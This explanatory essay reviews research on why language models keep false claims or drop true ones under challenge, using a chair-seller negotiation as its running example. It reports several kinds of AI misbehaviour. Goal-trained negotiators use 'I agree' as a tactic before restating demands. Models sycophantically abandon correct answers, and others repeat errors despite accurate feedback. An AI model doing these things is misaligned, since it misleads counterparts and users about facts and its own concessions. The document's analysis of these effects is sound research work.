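|---|---|---|
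| 90% | 67% | 14% |
| 50% | 95% | 60% |

Self-delusion and discounting could therefore combine. A model that discounted the objection correctly but started out overconfident would estimate a 14% chance that it was wrong, when the estimate should be 60%.

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how a listener should discount self-interested speakers. Their listener assumes that a speaker tries to bring about actions with a high value of

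λ · R_L + (1 − λ) · R_S

where R_L is the listener's benefit, R_S is the speaker's, and λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. In their simulations, the listener ignored a speaker it took to be wholly selfish but was willing to believe one who had nothing to gain. The researchers then asked 77 adults to rate a credit card that a stranger, neighbour, friend or romantic partner had recommended. As the model predicted, people trusted the recommendation less when the other person would earn a referral bonus, and more when they thought that person cared about them.

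A negotiating partner with a stake in the outcome can still be worth believing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that talk without proof is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient outcomes. For example, if the buyer has hired a van that holds 40 chairs, she wants the count to be right as much as the seller does.

The model should give weight to evidence it can check, whatever the partner's motive. The buyer may paste the stock list only to get a lower price, but the list still shows 40. To contradict a true claim with the list, she would have to forge or misread it. If that happened for 1% of true claims, there would be 9 such cases alongside 90 sound corrections, so a corrected claim would have a 91% chance of being false. If the model's instructions already contain the list, it can compare the two copies and doesn't need to rely on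 the buyer.

Motive still affects which evidence a partner shows. A buyer might paste last month's list or leave out a second warehouse, so the seller should check the list's date and whether it is complete. A rule also settles a dispute only if the partner states it correctly, and Sondej's caption about bounces shows how easily someone can get a rule wrong in good faith.

Discounting can explain why a negotiator resists a bare "that can't be right", but not why it ignores a stock list. It is also a poor explanation for a negotiator that apologizes and then repeats its offer, because one that distrusted the correction would have reason to dispute it.

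Language models can discount advice in simple settings. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made estimates from noisy images and then saw another player's number. Both models shifted their estimates further towards that number if they had supposedly seen it in secret than if the player had offered it as advice. They also shifted further when the two players shared the rewards than when they competed. In written scenarios that stated an adviser's payment and relationship to the listener, the answers of models without extended reasoning had correlations above 0.78 with the predictions of Oktar's model. For 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2.

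More recent models seem to err towards trust. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six models an adviser while they navigated websites, chose among online listings or selected code changes. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, from a baseline of about 70%. The models followed this advice even though they could often identify it as bad. When asked to rate the advised actions, they gave harmful ones negative scores on average and helpful ones positive scores.

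The study makes it unlikely that current models are generally distrustful, but they may still be distrustful in negotiations. The models in the study did not know the adviser's aim, whereas a seller knows that a buyer wants a low price. They also received the advice before making each choice and had no earlier claim to defend.

### What training rewards

A model might learn to hold its position by imitating people who do, or because training towards a goal rewards it for holding out. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tested both possibilities with small negotiating models. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided books, hats and balls that they valued differently. A model that only imitated these people was "overly willing to compromise", though one that imitated harder bargainers might have behaved differently.

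The researchers then trained a model to score points by practising against a fixed copy of the imitator. Before sending a message, the model simulated how the conversation might continue after each of several candidate messages and picked the one with the best expected score. Against the imitator, it reached agreement in 94.4% of dialogues and averaged 8.3 points out of 10, to its opponent's 4.2. Against people, it reached agreement in only 57.2% of dialogues, compared with 76.5% for the imitator.

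Lewis and colleagues observed that their goal-trained models tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. The models had learned to hold out because the imitator they practiced against gave way too easily. This worked less well on people, who often preferred no deal to giving in. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the model averaged 4.6 points with people, about the same as the imitator's 4.7.

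The goal-trained model also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. The researchers suggest that it had learned to use these openings to get its offers accepted, because in the human dialogues they usually came near the end and seldom met with further bargaining. The chair seller's apology followed by another offer of 60 chairs looks similar. A model could learn to use polite acknowledgement to close a deal without learning that it should also revise what it said.

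This evidence concerns demands rather than false claims, and a goal can also discourage false claims. In the experiment, neither side scored unless both recorded the same division, so a misunderstanding could lose both sides their points. A seller whose reward depended on delivering the chairs would lose reward by promising 60. Training would reinforce sticking to the false count only if the reward did not depend on the facts, for example if it was based on the price agreed in the chat, with no check of the stock.

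Training on human approval may have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues point out that training methods emphasize following instructions and satisfying users, which could teach a model to accept corrections even when they are false. Training could therefore make a model either stubborn or sycophantic, depending on what its developers reward, so this explanation is hard to test without knowing how they trained it.

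Training could also strengthen the influence of a model's earlier messages on what it writes next. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in training data and repetitive loops in a model's output. They greatly reduced the loops by selectively blocking the model's attention to repeated words during training. The loops can arise even if the training data contains none. Human text rarely repeats a whole sentence back to back, and the rate was 0.02% in the corpus that Xu and colleagues used.

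In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured *entropy*, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of the other four. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap before it was trained to be a chat assistant. In OLMo-3, the gap appeared after the first stage of assistant training and was wider by the end of the last. The gap was nearly absent in the smallest models tested and largest in the biggest.

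The influence of a model's own text is therefore not limited to small, old models. But the answers in this study were not disputed claims, and low entropy doesn't show which continuation is likely. If the most likely reply to a stock list is "you're right, there are 40", low entropy makes the model more certain to correct itself.

### Where the predictions differ

All three explanations can produce the same transcript, but they predict different effects when researchers change the conversation.

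| Explanation | Fresh context without the model's false messages | Same correction from a neutral party | Evidence the model can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own messages as evidence | False claims become much rarer | Little change | Helps, but less after many false messages |
| Discounting | Little change if the objector still has a motive | The model gives way more often | The model gives way whoever supplies it |
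| Training to hold a position | Little change, because the habit comes from training | Little change | The model may acknowledge it but not revise |

A fresh context would still leave some false claims. In the urn, it restores the original 20%, so researchers would also need to measure how often the model makes the error without any earlier false message. To distinguish copying from the effect that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured, they could keep the claim of 60 in the context but attribute it to a colleague. Copying requires only that the words are there, whereas the measured effect depends on the model having written them.

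The test with a neutral corrector also needs care, because neutral people often know more. A warehouse clerk, for example, has no interest in the price but has also counted the chairs, so the model might accept the clerk's correction for either reason. To isolate motive, researchers could have the same clerk send the same correction in two trials, one in which the model is told that the buyer pays the clerk a commission and one with no commission.

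The cleanest test of training's effect would compare how one model handles the same disputes before and after it is trained to win negotiations. If it clung to false claims only after training, even in fresh contexts, training would be the likely cause. If the difference disappeared in fresh contexts, training might instead have made the model more influenced by its own messages.

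## Experiments on models continuing from their own mistakes

When a model repeats a false claim after an objection, it may have reasons to doubt the person objecting, so it is hard to tell why the claim persists. Some researchers avoid this problem by putting an error into a model's context and letting the model continue without any objection. If the model still builds on the error, distrust of the other party cannot be the reason.

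The model may lack the knowledge to see the error, as when it plays a chair seller but has no stock list. Or it may have the knowledge and not use it, as when its instructions contain the list but it still wrongly writes "60". To distinguish between these two cases, most of the experiments also test whether the model can recognise the error, or do the task, in other circumstances. None of the experiments involves a negotiation.

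### Defending a wrong first word

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

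After giving a wrong answer, the models went on to justify it. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a new session, the researchers asked the same model about the claim alone, for example whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

The models probably didn't have the answer when they wrote the first word, since testing for a prime or tracing a route takes several steps. But when they wrote the explanation, they could usually have recognised it as false. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the correct response to a false claim was always "no", so a model that leaned towards "no" would also have scored well.

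Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, the answer contained a false claim that the model could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Current models that reason before answering don't have to commit to an answer in their first word, so the original error rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also looked only at errors within single answers, so it is closer to a seller that writes "yes, we have 60" and then invents a second storeroom to account for them than to one that repeats the number three messages later.

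### The same error in the user's turn

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who appears to have made the error. In one condition, a wrong statement such as "The answer is 3", in response to 1 + 1, stood in the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same words stood in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui calculated a *blind spot* from the share of cases in which the model still reached the right answer:

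blind spot = 1 − (share right after its own error) / (share right after the user's error)

Fourteen openly available models, answering without a separate reasoning stage, had an average blind spot of 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it recovered from 80% of the user's errors but only 28.4% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

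Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, slightly more than with reasoning switched on. The word hints that something may be wrong without identifying the error, so the models must already have had the knowledge to find it. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

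Tsui traced the problem to training data, which seldom shows a speaker making a mistake and then correcting it. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples with many such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of the examples weren't about mathematics, but the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new facts.

These results come from errors that Tsui planted, many of them obvious. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these natural errors. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, and may have missed some of the others for reasons besides ignorance. But missing knowledge could still explain most natural errors. If a seller miscopies a number from its stock list, the error is closer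 to Tsui's planted ones, while a delivery date invented with no schedule to consult is closer to the natural ones.

A model that detects an error may still not fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three older models. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must have revised some answers without first identifying what was wrong. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, corrected the smallest share, 16.7%, possibly because it got 94% of answers right and its few errors were on problems that are hard for it.

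Tsui's comparison changes both who made the error and whether the model is starting a new reply. The model starts a new reply after a user's error, but must correct its own error partway through a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two effects. Negotiators usually fall between these conditions, because the false claim is in their own earlier message but they are starting a new one. Their blind spot could be smaller than 64.5%.

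*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers further evidence that attribution matters. Models were more likely to flag an error in their own claim when it was presented as someone else's. Telling them to distrust themselves, or repeating the claim within their own reasoning, helped less. Models that already flagged most errors improved little, and each setting had only 30 cases.

Models can also be misled by errors they didn't make. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into the context, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as errors by the user. Performance fell by 10% to 62% depending on the model, and models became more susceptible as the number of mistaken assistant turns rose from two to ten. When seven openly available models answered difficult science questions incorrectly, they often chose the wrong answer already in the context. A model's performance without the planted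 mistakes was only weakly related to how much they misled it, which suggests that missing knowledge doesn't explain the whole effect.

For a negotiator, this means that a false number might persist whether the model or the buyer introduced it.

### Whether past errors cause new ones

In the urn illustration, each false statement makes the next one more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in a long but simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common English words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so they could do a single step of the task.

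The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They used a history with no errors as a comparison, to separate the effect of past mistakes from that of a long context, which can reduce accuracy by itself. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was. Larger models lost less accuracy in long contexts, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 99 correct turns. But their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors.

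Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. They suggest that training the models to succeed at tasks may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern, or that working through each turn from scratch may have reduced the influence of earlier turns.

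The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total properly, even if the previous total was wrong. By this measure, a seller that multiplied 60 chairs by 30 euros and got 1,800 would have made no new error, whether or not one of those figures was already wrong. The experiment shows that past mistakes can make a model's later work less accurate, but its main score does not show whether the model corrected an earlier mistake.

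The effect also seems to depend on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the opposite result for a counter that goes up by one at each step. It tested one family of models without reasoning, mostly with 20 runs per condition, and warns against extending the result to arithmetic.

Reasoning helps less when the mistake concerns the same problem the model is still solving. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding and puzzle tasks, with either no earlier attempt or incorrect drafts in the context. The drafts lowered performance and made the reasoning in new solutions more like the faulty reasoning in the drafts. The leading models also got worse, though less than the smaller open ones. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, repeatedly revised its own attempts, its answers got worse.

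The chair seller's situation is more like this experiment than the running total, because the question of how many chairs there are stays the same throughout the sale. A reasoning model might therefore calculate each new price correctly and still revert to its first count.

### Answering before the facts are in

A negotiator seldom learns everything at once. A buyer may ask for chairs, mention two messages later that they have to stack, and give her budget only at the end. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks in pieces like this. They divided 600 instructions for coding, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, captions and summaries into short statements. A second model played the user and revealed at most one per turn.

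For comparison, the models also received each original instruction whole and, in a separate test, all its pieces in one message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower when the pieces arrived over several turns than when the instruction arrived whole. With all the pieces in one message, performance was 95.1% of its level with the whole instruction, so the rewording explained little of the drop.

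The models often filled gaps with guesses, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. In the coding and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Every model did better in the late group. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 version of the paper that a model received credit for its best attempt, so answering early gave it more chances. The comparison still shows only a correlation, and the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

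In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers also grew longer with each attempt. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. This suggests that models kept adding to an early solution when they should have replaced it.

Most of the failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. When a model attempted the same divided instruction ten times, its good and bad runs differed by about 50 points on average. In good runs, it scored only 16% lower than with the complete instruction. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Laban and colleagues note that these models wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

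Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, add to the evidence that models have the ability to handle tasks split across several messages. They trained models to respond in these conversations as the same models did when given the whole task at once. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance without learning from a stronger model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also reject a lack of ability as the cause, but they blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. If they are right, a negotiator that offers the wrong goods may have misread the buyer's needs from the start and is not necessarily clinging to its first offer.

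### What happens without the model's earlier replies

If a model's early answers cause its later failures, removing them should reduce those failures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this on the same six kinds of task with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again.

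On tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanking out the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The average score across all tasks rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. The five models had scored about 18.6 points lower in divided conversations than with the full instruction, so blanking out the replies seems to have recovered only about a seventh of the loss, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of conversations.

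The average change was small, but results differed widely between tasks. Scores rose by 22.3 points for software commands and fell by 13.3 for code, where earlier replies may have contained useful work. A model's own text can therefore help it as well as mislead it. Removing the false count from a seller's context might also have removed the delivery terms the seller had correctly agreed with the buyer.

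Some of the changes could have come just from writing the answer a second time. To check this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B and let the model rewrite its final answer with its earlier replies intact. Answers written with those replies blanked out scored 35.8 points higher. So most of the gain was not luck, at least in these conversations, which the researchers had selected because the model had done worse in them than with the full instruction.

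They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But most individual replacements changed nothing, and the harmful replies were not reliably the most recent ones. Of 60 replacements with large effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model's earlier reply causing an error in a later one. A user asked for code to analyse data with one method, then told the model to use another. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the first, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

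### Which effects have shrunk

The effects that appeared when models answered without reasoning have shrunk most. The blind spot Tsui found almost disappeared in reasoning models, and past errors in the running total stopped affecting Qwen3 once it reasoned. The loss of accuracy in divided conversations has shrunk less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated its tests on newer models and found the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

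Li and colleagues' figures also point to a moderate improvement in newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o in the same test. Some models may already do much better. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. Other systems found the evidence they needed but failed to use it across turns, like a seller that has the stock list and still offers 60 chairs.

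In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models received new requirements over eight turns of a coding conversation. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked before. Later turns rarely restored that behaviour, but the users were asking for additions and did not point out what had broken.

Agents carrying out multi-step tasks recover more often. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 cases in which one error followed another in the same task, and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors without help, or 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some, which is close to the 20.6% they completed when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may have made both recovery and completion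 more likely.

An agent can often see that something has gone wrong, for example when a program fails to run, but a seller that offers 60 chairs when it has only 40 gets no such signal until the buyer objects or the delivery arrives short.

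## Experiments on telling a model that it is wrong

When the buyer disputes the count of 60 chairs, the model can err by keeping a false number or by giving up a true one. Some researchers report that models abandon correct answers under slight pressure, while others report that models repeat an error through ten rounds of accurate feedback. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the first group usually challenged right answers, while the second corrected wrong ones.

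### Giving up right answers

Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, had ChatGPT debate problems it had already solved correctly. A second copy of ChatGPT played a user who believed a wrong solution, and the two discussed each problem for two rounds with the shared goal of finding the right answer. The researchers ran every debate twice, switching who presented a solution first. ChatGPT agreed to a wrong answer in at least one of the two debates for 41.6% of the school mathematics problems. Across 14 sets of problems, this figure ranged from 22.8% to 95.9%. GPT-4 failed less often, but still at a considerable rate.

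Wang and colleagues read 30 of the failed mathematics debates. In half of them, ChatGPT apologized and adopted the user's solution. In another 30%, it argued back over something minor, such as rounding, and missed the serious error. The researchers suspect that developers trained the model to admit mistakes it could not identify, so it learned to recognize the form of a correction but not its content.

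A team at the University of Arizona tested seven models from 2023 to early 2025 in long conversations and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to the University of Arizona News article *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation when a conversation kept repeating false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven models did worse on obscure topics. DeepSeek-R1's rank as the most persuadable under increasingly argumentative prompts means little, because it was mostly due to sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret.

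Four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance, though a model that changed every answer on request could do the same. In a pattern the team calls "reverberation", a model alternates between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. This is more worrying for a negotiation, because a chair seller with this fault might agree to 40 in one message and return to 60 in the next. A test that stopped after the first reply would record a successful correction.

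Models also go along with claims they can recognise as false. In a 2026 test of five models, which one of the researchers described in an article republished by Stuff, a user fondly mentioned nonexistent scenes from well-known films and novels. Models sometimes accepted a claim they had rejected when checking it in a separate conversation. Claude resisted the false claims best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

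### Keeping wrong answers

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models almost ideal conditions for correcting themselves. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, wrote feedback that explained the error without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, with up to ten attempts in total, and could see its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning for Claude, on nine kinds of task.

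The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the score they could have reached by using all the sound feedback. On difficult science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%. A second model classified the errors that remained after ten attempts and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to resistance to clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 96% of the cases they checked.

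The models showed stubbornness most clearly on the multiple-choice questions, where they often returned to the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out. A model that crossed off each rejected option would reach the right one within a few attempts.

In other cases, "resistance" may be too strong a word. A model that fails a competition problem for the tenth time may have accepted that its answer was wrong and still be unable to find the right one. On multiplication with an unfamiliar set of rules, no model got above 20%, which looks more like inability than refusal. The chair seller's task is easier because the buyer tells it the number. The models also accepted a good deal of feedback. Llama 4 Maverick finished with 96.5% of the science questions right, and it scored 10.6 points higher with detailed feedback than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

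Jiang and colleagues looked for why models fail to improve after being told they are wrong, and ruled out most of the explanations they considered. Whether a model improved was not predicted by its confidence in its first answer, the popularity of the subject, or the number of reasoning steps the problem needed. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone do not explain the failures.

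### Measuring whether a model tells good challenges from bad

Neither kind of experiment can show whether a model responds to the merits of a challenge. In Jiang's test, the best policy was to change the answer whenever someone objected, and in Wang's it was never to change. A fair test has to include both valid and invalid challenges. Its result is a *discrimination score*:

discrimination = share of wrong answers the model drops after a valid challenge − share of right answers it drops after an invalid one

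Suppose a rigid model drops 20% of its wrong answers after valid challenges and 15% of its right answers after invalid ones. Its score is the difference, 5 points. A pliable model that drops 80% and 75% also scores 5. Although the first looks stubborn and the second sycophantic, they are equally bad at telling valid challenges from invalid ones.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, calculated this score for ten models on multiple-choice questions. A user suggested the correct option after a wrong answer, or a wrong option after a correct one. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, did not use the score, but it can be calculated from their data. Over three turns, they tried to persuade nine models of the correct answer if the first answer was wrong, or of a wrong answer if the first was correct. Some questions tested knowledge, and others asked for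 the safe response to a risky situation.

| Model | Drops wrong answers | Drops right answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nee and colleagues* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 19.4% | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8% | 49.9% | −14.1 |
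| *Tan and colleagues* | | | |
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 85.3% | 51.1% | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 26.3% | 12.5% | 13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 71.7% | 94.2% | −22.5 |

Most of these models are far from the extremes of the rigid and pliable examples, and the better ones distinguish valid corrections from invalid ones fairly well. But GPT-4o seemed stubborn on some subjects and sycophantic on others. It refused nearly three quarters of valid corrections on safety questions and gave up half of its right answers on knowledge questions. Safety training may have taught it to resist correction on certain topics, whether or not the correction is valid. If so, a developer who trains a negotiator never to go below a price floor should check that it has not also become harder to correct about the stock.

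The table covers only explicit suggestions, and wrong ones overturned just 3.9% of GPT-4o-mini's right answers. Nee and colleagues also had users express vague doubt or say that an expert disagreed. The model kept only 38% of its right answers through all three kinds of pressure, so doubt and appeals to authority must have caused most of the reversals.

Some of the conflict between studies comes from how they count changed answers. In SycEval, a widely used benchmark, a simulated user disputes answers to mathematical and medical questions. *PARROT* (2025) reports that SycEval found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but that most of the changes were from wrong answers to right ones. *FIGS* (2026) makes a similar point about SYCON Bench, which counts how often a model changes its position under repeated pressure. In scenarios where the user had good grounds to object, 14 of the 25 changes were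 correct updates.

The discrimination score has limits too. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a model that changed its answer whenever it was unsure, whatever the objection said, would still score above zero. The score can also rest on few cases, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got only 4.7% of Nee's questions wrong. That left about 26 questions to test whether it accepted corrections.

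Nor does it settle which model to use. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for what happens to accuracy when someone challenges every answer, right or wrong:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · c − a · k

Here *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers it gives up. Suppose the rigid and pliable models each make 100 claims, 80 of them true, and replace any false claim they drop with the true one. If a buyer disputes everything, the rigid model ends with 72 true claims and the pliable one with 36. If she disputes only the false claims, the rigid model ends with 84 and the pliable one with 96. Two models with the same discrimination score can therefore end with very different numbers of true claims, depending on how honestly the buyer objects.

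### What a model's own earlier answer does

Unlike a person, a model can be asked the same question again with no memory of its first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to isolate the effect of seeing an earlier answer. They asked a model, for example, whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, then asked again, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also gave another model's response and stated how often that model was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. This other model was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, regardless of which answer was correct.

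Most of the models were much less likely to change their answer when it was visible. The table shows how often they changed it when the adviser disagreed.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |

GPT-4o is the exception here, although when the adviser said nothing, it changed 0.7% of its answers if it could see them, compared with 35.2% if they were hidden. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, could not use the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it.

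The researchers could also measure Gemma 3 12B's confidence. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. But the model also overreacted to disagreement. With its answer hidden, it gave agreeing advice about the right weight, but its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have when the adviser disagreed. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and it would switch answers. Gemma even tended to follow an adviser who was right only half the time, which made the advice worthless, unless it had started out more than about 77% sure.

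So the same model was both too attached to its answer and too sensitive to criticism. When its answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two biases nearly cancelled out, leaving its final confidence only about 9 points too high on average. If a change in the setting strengthened one of the biases, a model that looked well balanced in one conversation could look stubborn or sycophantic in the next.

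Kumaran and colleagues then tested three explanations for the attachment. One was that the model merely copied its earlier answer, in which case it should have kept wrong answers as readily as right ones. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always answered correctly, and in some trials presented the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of the right ones. The 66-point difference is a rough measure of how well it told them apart, though both figures combine trials with agreeing, opposing and no advice. The model still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, even though it could easily check them.

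To test whether the model kept visible answers because it relied on text in the prompt more than on its memory, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were as visible as the answer. The model still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%). This resembles the chair sale, where the stock list and the false count are both in the context.

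The attachment disappeared only when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer about as often as when it was hidden. This comparison can show whether Gemma kept the answer because it was copying visible text or because the answer was presented as its own, and the result supports the second explanation. If a seller behaves like Gemma, it might correct a colleague's "60" but defend the same figure when it is its own.

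Other experiments did not consistently find this effect. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared users who suggested an answer before the model replied with users who did so afterwards. In three of their five tests, the models followed the user more often when the suggestion came afterwards, even though they had already given an answer. Their users also told the model that it was wrong, whereas Kumaran's adviser only gave a different answer, and direct criticism may outweigh a model's attachment to its own answer. Wang's debates produced mixed results. When ChatGPT had presented its solution first, it lost more debates about mathematics but fewer about formal logic.

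How readily a model drops an earlier answer also depends on how typical that answer is for the model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories and then had a user push back. In some conversations, they replaced the model's usual verdict with one that it gave only occasionally. When the user then asserted the opposite, nine of ten models dropped the unusual verdict 33 to 77 percentage points more often than they did without pushback. By analogy, a seller model that rarely writes "60 chairs" should be easy to correct when it does. If it would write 60 in eight conversations out of ten, the same correction works against its usual tendency.

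### What the objector says

A buyer can correct a model by naming an answer ("there are 40 chairs") or just by objecting ("I don't think that's right"). Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer, on its own, raised the share of replies that adopted the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the strength of the objection. This helps to explain why Jiang's models looked so stubborn and Tan's so compliant, since Jiang's feedback withheld the answer and every message in Tan's experiment stated one.

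Models also differ in which kind of objection makes them change their answers. Huang and Zhang compared users who asserted the opposite verdict with users who only questioned the model's verdict. How a model ranked under one kind of pressure was almost no help in predicting how it ranked under the other. Compared with no pushback, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when a user fairly confidently asserted the opposite, but only 5 points more often when a user mildly disputed the verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points under the confident assertion and 22 under the mild dispute. A developer who tests a negotiator only with "are you sure?" may therefore learn little about how it handles a buyer who states a different number.

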